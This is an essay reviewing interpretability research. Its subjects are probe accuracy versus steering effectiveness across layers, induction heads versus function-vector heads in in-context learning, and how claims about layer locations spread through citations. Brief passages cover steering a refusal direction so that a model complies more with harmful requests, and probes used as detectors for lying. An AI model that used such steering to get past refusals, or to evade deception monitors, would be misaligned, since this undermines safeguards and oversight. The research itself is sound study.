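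They steered by adding the difference between the average activations of the two classes. For truthfulness, they measured how much this raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and measured the shift in log-odds from words like "terrible" to words like "great". The table shows some results for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers. The probe score is the chance that a random true answer (or positive review) scores higher than a random false (or negative) one, so guessing would give 0.5.

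| Layer | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
| 16 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.977 | 1.109 |
| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Truthfulness steering worked best at layer 10 of 32 in Llama, 14 of 32 in Qwen 3.5 and 21 of 48 in Gemma 3, and had less effect in later layers. Probe scores, however, varied by at most 0.04 from three eighths of the way through the layers onward in all three models. In Llama, steering at layer 10 raised the probability of the true answer relative to its strongest rival by a factor of about 1.6. Steering at layer 28 had almost no effect, although the probe detected truthfulness nearly as well there.

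Sentiment steering behaved differently. Its effect stayed strong through the upper layers of Llama, kept getting stronger in Qwen, and peaked exactly halfway up in Gemma. One likely reason is how the two effects were measured. Steering at a late layer can directly raise the scores of words like "great", which is all the sentiment test requires. True answers use different words for each question, so raising the scores of a fixed set of words would not make them all more likely.

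The comparison between layers isn't quite fair, because Sadeghi and Becker set a separate limit at each layer on how much steering could change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences. For truthfulness in Llama, the limit was about 15 times as high at layer 28 as at layer 4. This can't explain why truthfulness steering failed in Llama's upper layers, because the higher limit allowed larger side effects there. If the limit rose similarly for sentiment, it could explain part of the strong effect of sentiment steering in late layers.

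### A good probe can be a poor push

Steering at a probe's best layer can also fail because the probe's direction is poor for steering. Suppose an activation vector has two numbers, $(c + n,\; n)$, where $c$ is the concept and $n$ is unrelated noise. Subtracting the second number from the first gives exactly $c$, so the best probe has the direction $(1, -1)$. The averages of the two classes differ only in the first number, so the mean difference has the direction $(1, 0)$.

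If later layers respond only to the first number, a push of length 1 along the mean difference changes that number by the full 1. A push of the same length along the probe's direction changes it by only 0.71. It also changes the second number by the same amount, which may disturb something else. The second number helps the probe because it shows the noise, but changing it has no effect on the concept.

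Sadeghi and Becker tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ is the mean difference, $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects heavily for this variation, as a good probe does, while a very large one yields the mean difference. At the layer chosen for the main experiments, the best probes scored 0.96 to 0.98 and the mean difference 0.60 to 0.89. But for truthfulness, pushing along the best probe's direction had only 21 to 64 percent of the effect of pushing along the mean difference when the side effects were equal. In Gemma, the mean difference was little better than guessing as a probe for truthfulness, but pushing along it still changed the answers.

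In 59 of 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the mean difference than those that worked best for probing. Using the probe's direction made steering less effective by varying amounts, though. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference.

This helps to interpret a result from Bigelow and colleagues. When they steered one layer along the direction of their happiness probe, probes at the next few layers detected the change, but it soon faded and the model's ratings stayed the same. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the change lasted to the output. They think the later layers corrected for the change made at a single layer.

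That is plausible, given the evidence for self-repair. But the mean difference did work when applied at a single layer, so later layers don't undo every change to a story's apparent emotion. They may hardly use the probe's direction. The fading is also hard to interpret by itself, because each layer has its own probe, and a change can remain in the residual stream without the later probes detecting it. Finally, steering eight layers means pushing eight times, so a test of whether spreading out the push matters would have to compare it with a single push as strong as all eight together.

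### How far apart are the peaks?

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim that the best layers for reading and steering differ. They studied emotions in three models that accept text, audio and images. They trained probes to recognize five emotions in one medium and tested them in another. To steer, they added an emotion's direction while the model wrote text, then used a separate classifier to measure how strongly the text expressed that emotion.

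In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Omni, with layers numbered from 0 to 27, probes trained on sound or images recognized emotions in text best at layer 27. In a sweep with 16,800 generated texts, steering peaked overall at layer 20. The best single layer for steering was 18 for joy, 17 for anger and 20 for sadness.

Wang and colleagues report that steering in the right region was 26 times as effective as steering at the probe's best layer, layer 27. But they steered four layers at once in that region, which raised the probability of joy by 0.549, and compared this with steering layer 27 alone, which raised it by 0.021. Steering layer 18 alone raised it by 0.152, about seven times as much as layer 27. Both ratios are unreliable because the effect at layer 27 could easily be zero (its 95 percent interval runs from −0.078 to 0.128). Layer 27 is also the model's last layer, so no later layer could process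 the change.

The gap between the peaks also looks less important because the probe had already reached 95 percent of its best accuracy at layer 20. Someone who chose the earliest layer with nearly the best accuracy would have steered in the right place. The probe was a poor guide here mainly because its accuracy kept rising slightly in later layers, where steering no longer worked.

Wang and colleagues suggest that steering works while the model has a stable representation of the emotion but hasn't yet chosen its words. With the logit lens, they found that the word for the target emotion typically entered the model's top 50 candidates only at layer 23. They turned this idea into a formula for the steering effect at layer $L$:

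$$\text{steer}(L) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(L) - \theta)\times\max(0,\ L_{\max} - L - \tau)$$

The formula's first factor requires the concept to be readable enough, and its second requires enough layers to remain. The formula predicted the right layer in Qwen but was off by one layer in Phi-4 and by nine in MiniCPM. However, $\theta$ and $\tau$ were fitted separately to each model's steering peak. Because two numbers were adjusted to predict one layer per model, the results in Qwen and Phi-4 are only weak evidence for the formula.

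Across the three models, the best layer for probing was at 0.29, 0.81 and 1.00 of the network's depth, and the best layer for steering was at 0.48, 0.54 and 0.74. Wang and colleagues call the steering region an architectural invariant, but three layers picked at random would lie that close together about one time in six. The steering peak for MiniCPM is also doubtful, because steering that model toward joy with four layers had no detectable effect. Without MiniCPM, the only evidence for the region is two models whose peaks are a quarter of the network's depth apart.

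The researchers had decided in advance to count a gap of at least five layers between the reading and steering peaks as a dissociation, and they found gaps of 7, 10 and 9. This criterion is easy to meet when the curves are flat or noisy. If both peaks fell at random in a 28-layer model, they would be at least five layers apart about 70 percent of the time. The two curves were positively correlated in every model (between 0.36 and 0.55), so layers that were better for reading tended to be somewhat better for steering too.

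### A difference in training

The gap can also depend on the model's training objective. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compared two small diffusion language models, MDLM and SEDD, with the same architecture and training data. MDLM learned to fill in masked tokens, while SEDD learned to estimate the relative probabilities of alternative texts.

In MDLM, a sentiment probe worked best at layer 8, but steering worked best at layers 5 to 7, where it could shift the share of positive texts by 74.2 percentage points. In SEDD, the later layers were best for both. Steering layers 8 to 10 produced a shift of 90.8 points, compared with 38.8 for layers 5 to 7.

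Zhou and colleagues attribute MDLM's result to the number of layers left to amplify a change. That can't fully explain it, since SEDD has just as many layers left after layer 7 and still responded much better to later steering. They conclude that the training objective determines where steering works. The comparison is well controlled, but it includes only one model per objective.

A third model, LLaDA, learned to fill in masked tokens, as MDLM did. Zhou and colleagues see a similar gap between its best layers for reading and steering, but in the reverse order. The features that best distinguished the two classes were at layer 14 of 32, whereas steering was strongest at layer 26. Probe accuracy had leveled off by layer 26, so someone using a probe to choose the layer might well have picked a good one.

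Diffusion models build up a text over many steps, so they can also be used to test whether steering has a window. In MDLM, half of the change in topic features happened within the first 2 percent of the steps, and half of the change in sentiment features within the first 23 percent. Zhou and colleagues concentrated their steering in the periods when each attribute was forming. The attributes were expressed about as strongly as with constant steering (89.1 versus 89.5 percent on average), and the text was more natural. Its average perplexity, a measure of how poorly another model predicts the text, was 59.7 instead of 86.3. This fits the idea of a window, though in time rather than depth.

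### When the answer is a single word

Steering at the middle layer can have almost no effect when the goal is to change a specific answer. Billa steered Gemma 2 2B on five kinds of prompts, including sums, capitals and opposites. At layer 13 of 26, steering raised the probability of the target word by at most 0.006. At layers 23 and 24, the increase was 0.157 to 0.386 for four of the five kinds.

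In another test, Billa tried to make two models answer "Paris" where the right answer was "London". Steering the middle layer left the sampled answers unchanged in both. Steering layer 22 of 26 in Gemma, or layer 13 of 16 in a small OLMo model, changed them to "Paris". OLMo's output then placed the British government in Paris and continued, "and the French government is based in Paris." This suggests that the steering did more to make the word "Paris" likely than to change what the model represents about Britain.

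Billa explains the pattern by how well the steering vector lines up with the model's output matrix. If multiplying the vector by this matrix gives "Paris" a high score, adding the vector late in the network makes "Paris" more likely. The logit lens measures this kind of alignment at each layer. With the final layer excluded, steering where the logit lens was most accurate gave at least 99.6 percent of the best possible effect for all five kinds of prompts. But Billa measured success by the probability of a single word, which favors a method based on output words. The logit lens may be a worse guide for a trait like politeness, which no single word expresses.

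In the same study, ordinary probes were more than 93 percent accurate at every layer and for every kind of prompt, but steering at the layer where a probe was most accurate sometimes had almost no effect. For sequences, steering there raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. It achieved 40 percent of the best effect for capitals and other geography, and 87 percent for arithmetic. Billa left out the other two kinds because they had too few target prompts.

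The 93 percent accuracy is also weak evidence that the probe works well. For sequences, the target was "November", which was the right answer to only 10 of 433 prompts. If the probe had to separate these prompts from the rest, as Billa's description suggests, always answering "not November" would be 97.7 percent accurate. The probe's best layer would then be close to arbitrary, and steering there would be a poor test of whether probe accuracy predicts where steering works.

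For refusal, the best layers for reading and steering match more closely. In a 16-layer Llama model, Billa found a direction that separated 40 harmful requests from 40 harmless ones. In the first three layers, it separated them with 65 to 88 percent accuracy, but steering didn't make the model comply more often. From layer 8 upward, it separated them well and steering worked, so the middle layer and later ones were all reasonable choices.

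### Is the middle a good default?

For broad traits, the best layer for reading is a good first guess at the best layer for steering. In Sadeghi and Becker's sweep, the best layer for reading truthfulness or sentiment was always between 0.44 and 0.56 of the model's depth. Probes at 0.44, which they had chosen in advance for their main experiments, scored on average within 0.004 of the best layer. Steering for truthfulness worked best at or somewhat below this depth, and Wang and colleagues' steering for emotions worked best at or somewhat above the middle. These results are consistent with Acevedo and colleagues' finding that meaning is clearest in the central layers.

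"The middle" is too broad to tell researchers which layer to steer. The steering peaks just mentioned range from 0.31 to 0.74 of the depth, and a small error in the choice of layer can remove most of the effect. Steering Llama for truthfulness at layer 16, halfway up, had less than half the effect of steering at layer 10. In Gemma, moving from layer 21 to layer 27 of 48 lost more than 90 percent of the effect. If steering one middle layer does nothing, that is only weak evidence that the model can't be steered.

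The best layer for steering also depends on the concept, even within a single model. In the 28-layer diffusion model Dream, Zhou and colleagues found the strongest features for steering sentiment at layer 17 and the strongest for steering topic at layer 23. Probe accuracy had leveled off from layer 13 to 23, so only the steering results distinguished these layers.

### Detectors at a single layer

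Developers can use probes to watch for safety-relevant behavior, such as lying. A probe only needs to read a concept, so it can work well at a layer where steering fails. Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that many layers would work for familiar kinds of text, although small differences in score between layers can matter. In Llama, the truthfulness probe ranked a false answer above a true one in 4.0 percent of pairs at layer 14 and 6.3 percent at layer 28, an increase of more than half.

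Token position mattered more than the layer. The probes read the last token of each text. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same directions to score every token and kept the highest score, as a detector meant to catch a single suspicious moment might, performance on truthfulness fell by 0.05 to 0.10. They had fitted the directions to last tokens, so a detector trained on all positions might do better. But someone who tests a detector at the end of finished answers may overestimate how well it will work during a conversation.

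The choice of layer may also matter more on unfamiliar inputs. Sadeghi and Becker tested their probes on the same kinds of text used in training and found little difference between layers. Wang and colleagues trained probes on sound or images and tested them on text, and the best layer ranged from 10 of 36 in one model to the last of 28 in another. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the contrast in results to the change of medium. Still, a developer who wants a detector to recognize new forms of deception should choose its layer using examples that differ from the training data.

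Even an accurate detector may detect something other than the intended concept. The truthfulness probes read answers from the dataset, so they show that a model's activations distinguish true from false statements. They don't show whether the model is trying to deceive someone, and testing more layers wouldn't show that either.

The order of the layers matters in systems that use a detector to decide when to steer. If the detector reads layer 27 and steering works best at layer 20, the detector's result comes too late to steer the current token, so the system would have to run the token again or wait for the next one. Reading earlier may work nearly as well, since the probe in Wang and colleagues' Qwen model was almost as accurate at layer 20.

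Sadeghi and Becker tested such a combination on obscure factual questions. Steering Llama toward saying "I don't know" raised its abstention rate by 44 percentage points on questions where its wrong answer had been unstable across repeated attempts, and by 7 points on questions it had answered correctly. When they steered only the questions that a probe had flagged, the 7-point increase fell to 2 points and they kept 65 percent of the benefit. Selecting questions by the model's uncertainty about its first output word instead kept 90 percent of the benefit and cut the 7-point increase by somewhat more than half. They probed for "unknown" at ten depths but steered toward it at only one, so a different pair of layers might work better.

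## How do expectations about location spread?

Expectations about location spread mostly through ordinary research habits. Researchers repeat a finding without its qualifications, teachers turn it into a rule of thumb, tools come with preset layers, and many studies use the same few models. There is at least one clear example of each, but that doesn't show how common these habits are. Corrections also spread, though less reliably, and researchers sometimes cite critical papers as if they supported the original finding.

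### From "exploratory" to "known"

In 2019, Tenney and colleagues reported that BERT's layers follow the steps of the classical language pipeline. They called the work exploratory and noted that they had studied only one kind of model, so further work would have to show how general the pattern was. These limits appear in the body of the paper, but many people read only the abstract. The abstract mentions that BERT often revises its decisions, but it also refers to the "regions responsible for each step", which sounds like a causal claim even though the experiments measured only what probes could read.

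The expectation was older than this evidence. In 2018, Matthew Peters and colleagues observed that lower layers of a language model encode more local grammar and higher layers more complex meaning, and Tenney and colleagues built on their work. In their 2022 critique of the pipeline claim, Niu and colleagues complained that the early studies seemed limited to "observational confirmations of what they sought to find". This criticism is a little harsh, since the results could have put the tasks in a different order. Still, people are probably less likely to check a result that matches what they already believe.

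*TopoAct* (Rathore, Chalapathi and colleagues, 2019), which presents a tool for visualizing how a network's activations cluster, introduces the pattern with the words "It is known that". The paper first appeared in December 2019, but a later version cites work from 2020, so the phrase may come from a revision. According to the paper, BERT's lower layers capture local grammar and the meanings of words out of context, and later layers capture the structure and meaning of whole sentences. Under this description, both lower and later layers capture some grammar and some meaning, so almost any cluster would fit.

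In layer 3, for example, the tool separated adjectives for size, such as "bigger", from adjectives for goodness, such as "best". In layer 12, the last one, it separated "me" from "my". The first distinction is about meaning and the second is largely about grammar, which is the reverse of what "grammar early, meaning late" suggests. Rathore and colleagues nevertheless report that their experiments confirm the earlier results. They also warn that users of the tool might adjust its settings until they see what they want.

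In January 2026, Acevedo and colleagues described the pipeline as the "emergent consensus" about large language models, though they said their own results confirmed it only partially. The claim had grown to cover language models in general, and the processing that layers perform as well as the information that probes can read in them. Just before this sentence, the paper lists examples of probing studies, including one by Li and Subramani that found little sign that later layers replace grammar with meaning, and apparently also the 2022 critique. Acevedo and colleagues don't explicitly cite these papers as evidence for the consensus, but many readers will take them that way.

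In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (May 2026), Hardy and Padó wrote that a significant body of work "demonstrates" a hierarchy like the pipeline. They kept two of the original limits by making the claim only about models that read in both directions, as BERT does, and by mentioning that such models can revise earlier decisions. But for the hierarchy itself they cited only a 2018 paper by Peters and colleagues, which is older than the study that made the pipeline famous, and they didn't mention the critique there.

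A claim can also seem to gain independent support when researchers cite each other in a chain. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026), a review of 337 papers on grammar in transformers, describes the changes from layer to layer as gradual and overlapping, which is close to what the critique concluded. But it cites Lad and colleagues' work on deleting and swapping layers for the idea that models move from surface cues to deeper grammatical structure. Those experiments didn't test this idea. Lad and colleagues relied on earlier studies for it, including the work on BERT's pipeline. Someone who counts both papers as evidence is partly counting the same experiments twice.

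### What induction heads do

The expectation that in-context learning happens in induction heads has a better documented history, because the researchers who proposed it graded their own evidence.

Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later contains the name "Michael" again. To continue with "Jordan" and not "Jackson", a model can look up what followed "Michael" the first time. Two attention heads in different layers do this together:

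1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The vector at "Jordan" now records that "Michael" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Michael" searches for a position with a matching record. It finds "Jordan" and raises the score of "Jordan" as the next token.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, even a pair that never occurred in training. A model with only one layer can't follow it, because the second head needs the output of the first.

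*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head has to attend to the token that came next in the first copy and raise that token's score. The tokens are random so that the head can't rely on familiar phrases. In practice, researchers often measure only the average share of attention that a head gives to the right token.

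This shortcut can miss some copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models that were trained with a penalty on the usual attention pattern but still learned to repeat random sequences, by reading the information from neighboring positions. So a head with a low score may still be involved in copying.

### How Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads more than 50,000 times. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved sharply early in training, just as induction heads formed. When the researchers changed the architecture to shift when induction heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too. In small models, switching off the induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

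They proposed that induction heads "might" account for most in-context learning in large models too. The heads would have to do more than copy exactly, so the team suggested that they could also complete looser patterns, in which the earlier tokens are only similar to the current ones. They called the evidence for this preliminary and indirect, and graded it by type of model:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models with only attention | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
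|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They warned that something else might explain the correlations in large models. But they also argued that many measurements changed smoothly from small to large models, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism stayed the same.

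How Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning also mattered. They subtracted the model's loss at the 50th token of a text from its loss at the 500th. Loss is higher when the model predicts worse, so if it falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the score is −0.4 and the model has benefited from the extra context. Most other researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in the prompt, such as a list of countries and their capitals. Olsson and colleagues explained this difference and acknowledged that few-shot learning had received more attention, but a reader who skipped the explanation would easily take their result to be about few-shot learning.

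The survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) drops some of the earlier grading of the evidence. It states that empirical studies have demonstrated the causal relationship between induction heads and in-context learning, without separating small models from large ones. But it also calls for further ablations and notes that the account leaves out MLPs.

### A rival kind of head

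Eric Todd and colleagues had meanwhile described another candidate in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). A function vector is a compact representation of a task. If researchers extract one for "give the capital" and add it to a model's activations, the model can do the task without useful examples in the prompt. In GPT-J, many of the heads that contributed most to these vectors attended to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would. But some of these heads didn't show the induction pattern on random tokens.

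Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they first averaged each head's output over ordinary prompts for a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "France" might come with "Tokyo", and replaced the head's output with its average. The score measures how much this helps the model find the right answer $y$:

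$$\text{FV score} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head set to its average}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score (about 20 heads in a model with 1,024) included none of the top 2 percent by function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the two scores were related, since in most models function-vector heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

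Yin and Steinhardt then ablated between 1 and 20 percent of the heads and measured few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also reduced it more than removing random heads did. Earlier researchers had found the same effect from removing induction heads and taken it as evidence that these heads are important for few-shot learning.

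In the next experiment, they removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. When they removed function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially. So the earlier effect came mostly from heads that scored highly on both measures. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally, which is evidence against the assumption that the mechanism stays the same as models grow.

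The result was reversed for the loss difference, the measure Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. Both papers can therefore be right about what they measured. Yin and Steinhardt think the two meanings of "in-context learning" explain most of the apparent conflict.

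### How strong is the case against induction heads?

The comparison gives function-vector heads an advantage, because heads chosen for their effect will usually have a larger effect. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads by their effect on few-shot tasks and then tested them on other few-shot tasks, but they selected induction heads by their attention to random tokens. This advantage can't explain why removing the remaining induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads, though self-repair might hide part of the induction heads' contribution.

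The measured effect of induction heads also depends on how they are defined. If a head acts as both an induction head and a function-vector head, leaving it intact excludes its contribution from that effect, even if induction is part of how it helps. Yin and Steinhardt considered the possibility that some function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. They thought this was unlikely to be the full explanation, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of harm.

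Induction heads may also matter more during training than afterward. In the Pythia models, they appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000. Many of them started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and the researchers saw no heads change in the opposite direction. They speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. Testing this would require suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

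The evidence that induction heads perform copying remains good. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced two models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance at predicting artificial token sequences, while removing the same number of random other heads had little effect. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of induction heads from that of function-vector heads, but one would expect induction to help most with exact sequences.

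Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) drew a similar boundary in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, between heads that copy whole words or concepts and heads that copy individual tokens. Without the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. The concept-level heads were responsible for tasks such as translating words, and the researchers think these heads may be relevant to in-context learning more broadly.

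Even where induction heads matter, other parts of the same layer may matter too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested copying in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and found that removing the strongest induction head changed the in-context learning score by 1.41, while removing the MLP in the same layer changed it by 2.16. The paper therefore claims only that induction circuits are involved, not that attention matters more than the MLP.

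### What happened to the correction?

Yin and Steinhardt published their results in early 2025, and later papers treat them differently. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) cites them in a list of studies that found attention heads affecting in-context learning. Its next sentence credits Olsson and colleagues with the view that induction heads are "primarily responsible" for in-context learning, without mentioning that this conflicts with Yin and Steinhardt's results. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), from the same month, more cautiously calls the heads "particularly important" and locates them in two-layer transformers.

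*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) again attributes to Olsson and colleagues the view that induction heads are the "primary mechanism" of in-context learning. It adds that Crosbie and Shutova later corroborated this by showing that removing induction heads lowers few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt had already reproduced that kind of result and traced most of it to the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads.

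In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should study how models develop during training, and present induction heads as a success of this approach. They say that later work has "deepened and complicated" the link between induction heads and in-context learning, and cite Yin and Steinhardt for the finding that models rely less on induction heads as they memorize each task in their weights. Yin and Steinhardt actually found that other heads are mainly responsible for learning from examples in the prompt, and they didn't measure memorization of tasks. Biderman and colleagues conclude that researchers can be confident in an association confirmed in this way, so they use a paper that challenged the usual view of induction heads as part of the case for it.

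Critics can also leave out details. In their background section, Yin and Steinhardt say that Olsson and colleagues studied small attention-only models with one to three layers. Olsson and colleagues also studied larger models with MLPs, and explicitly rated the evidence from those models as weaker. A reader who knows only this summary would think the original claim had less support than it did.

Other recent papers are more careful. Beckmann and Queloz call induction heads a "crucial component" in large models but warn that the evidence is mainly behavioral. Barez and colleagues limit the causal claim from ablation to the attention-only model and say that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes induction heads only as a central mechanism for copying. It reports that 1.7-billion-parameter models with a built-in copying component copied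 better than ordinary ones, despite having 4 induction heads rather than 13 to 15. A correction that had reached only some researchers would produce this mixture of old and new wording.

### A rule of thumb in a tutorial

*Anti-Patterns & Common Mistakes*, an undated online tutorial on mechanistic interpretability, calls it a mistake to look for factual recall in early layers, because recall is "usually in mid-to-late MLPs". Tracing studies place it lower, for instance at about layers 15 to 17 of 48 in GPT-2 XL. The tutorial gives no source for its claim. It may combine the tracing results with older work on BERT, which placed knowledge neurons in the topmost layers, but this is a guess.

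The tutorial tells students to run a layer sweep first and then concentrate on the layers with large effects. This remedy is better than the tutorial's rule because students who follow it can discover if the rule is wrong for their model. The tutorial also advises them to compare any pattern they find with patterns in shuffled data, and to write down a hypothesis before looking at the examples that activate a feature.

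The tutorial's troubleshooting advice could work in the opposite direction. It lists five things to check when patching has no effect, such as whether the student chose the right layer or changed the prompt enough. All five are possible faults in the setup, and the list omits the possibility that the expected mechanism isn't there, so a student might keep adjusting the experiment until it works. The tutorial also recommends Olsson and colleagues' paper as one of three essential readings, but doesn't pair it with the later work on function-vector heads.

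We don't know how many people have used this tutorial or whether other tutorials give similar advice, but it shows how a finding about a few models can become a general instruction about where to look.

### Preset layers

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use public ones. The developers of a public collection may have concentrated on certain layers. Hardy and Padó used such autoencoders to look for features that respond to grammatical errors. They followed Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, in choosing layers 25, 50, 65 and 85 percent of the way through the network. They used the same depths for all six of their models, including GPT-2 and Qwen models, which the collection doesn't cover.

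Hardy and Padó report the best layer for each of 13 grammatical phenomena in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. It was layer 10 for eight of them and layer 7 for the other five. They describe these layers as concentrated in the middle of the network and consistent with earlier work. But layer 10 is near the top, and it is the deepest of the four depths they tested, so a later layer may be even better for those eight phenomena.

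"Best" is a weak label here, because Hardy and Padó chose the layer that passed the most of three tests. The expectation didn't decide their main result. They required candidate features to pass all three tests together and reported that the features almost never did. The expectation seems to have affected only how they described the locations.

Researchers can also inherit a choice of layers from an editing method, as Boglioni and colleagues did when they reused AlphaEdit's range. Anyone who runs a method with its published settings does the same, often with good reason, since the developers may have tested those settings thoroughly. The risk of choosing the wrong layers is greatest when someone applies the settings to a different model or kind of knowledge.

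### Many studies of a few models

A location can also seem well established because many researchers have studied the same network. Graichen and colleagues collected 3,074 results from papers up to July 2025. BERT accounts for 30 percent of them, or 58 percent with its variants included. About 69 percent of the papers study only English. Only 19 percent of the studies use methods that intervene on the model, so most of this evidence shows what researchers can observe in the model rather than what the model uses.

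In 56 of the studies, researchers used probes to find the layers where grammar was easiest to read, and these were most often the middle layers. This doesn't match the popular version of the pipeline, in which early layers handle grammar. The studies usually describe grammar as clearer in the middle layers, not as confined to them. Graichen and colleagues also note that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers in different places, so the agreement is less precise than it sounds.

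Agreement among the 56 studies is weaker evidence than it would be if each had used an unrelated model, because studies of the same model are all affected by that model's peculiarities. Repeated studies of one model can give a precise result for that model, but they provide little information about others.

Probing may also be too easy a test. Among 147 studies that used it, 85 percent reported recovering grammatical information. Success didn't differ much between grammatical phenomena, whereas in tests of behavior, models did clearly better on some phenomena than on others. Graichen and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias may explain part of the high success rate.

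Even models with the same architecture and training data can differ, because training starts from random weights. Biderman and colleagues say that most research on circuits examines a single model, often at one point in training. They cite a 2025 study by Rivière and Trott, which found that the attention heads most responsible for distinguishing between senses of an ambiguous word were in different layers across models that differed only in their random seed.

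The layer where a particular head appears may vary between training runs of the same model. Researchers could check by training the model from several seeds and searching for the head in each, but this is expensive for large models. Claims about a broad region, such as "the middle", are more likely to hold across seeds than claims about a specific layer, such as layer 8.

### Did a critique of probing change the field?

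In 2022, Yonatan Belinkov published an influential critique of probing that warned, among other concerns, that a probe can find information the model doesn't use. In Graichen and colleagues' database, the number of probing studies of models like BERT fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023. They suggest that growing awareness of the method's limits may explain the drop.

Other causes are also plausible. Interest in the subject peaked in 2022, so studies that used other methods became less common too. Researchers were also moving from models like BERT to ones that write text from left to right. And the criticism wasn't new, since John Hewitt and Percy Liang had asked in 2019 whether a successful probe reveals something about the model or has merely learned the task.

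The critique probably had some effect, because probing declined relative to other methods, which a general decline in interest wouldn't explain. To estimate how much, someone could count the studies that examined BERT-like models without probes in the same two years. If their number fell just as steeply, the move to newer models would explain most of the change.

Researchers can also use a method less without giving up the beliefs it produced. The "emergent consensus" of January 2026 came more than three years after the critiques by Belinkov and by Niu and colleagues. When researchers abandon a method, they may stop retesting its old results, which can keep appearing in the introductions of papers that use other methods.

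### Has anyone measured the spread?

None of these papers measures how the expectations spread through citations. Niu and colleagues called the pipeline "widely accepted" in 2022 but named only five papers as examples, two of them by Tenney and colleagues. Graichen and colleagues counted models, methods and findings, but not citations between papers.

In 2009, Steven Greenberg traced how a claim spread through research on a muscle disease. He mapped 242 papers and 675 citations, and found that researchers mostly cited the papers that supported the claim and rarely the ones that weakened it. Someone could do the same for the pipeline claim by collecting the papers that cite Tenney and colleagues and recording whether each one presents the claim as settled, whether it cites the critique, and whether it describes the critique correctly.

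It would be harder to measure how far these expectations influence experiments. One researcher may repeat the claim in an introduction and still test every layer, while another may never mention it but use a tool's default layers. Hardy and Padó's four depths and Boglioni and colleagues' editing range are direct evidence that researchers adopt other people's choices of layers. Restating a claim as settled plausibly also changes where people look, but this is an inference.
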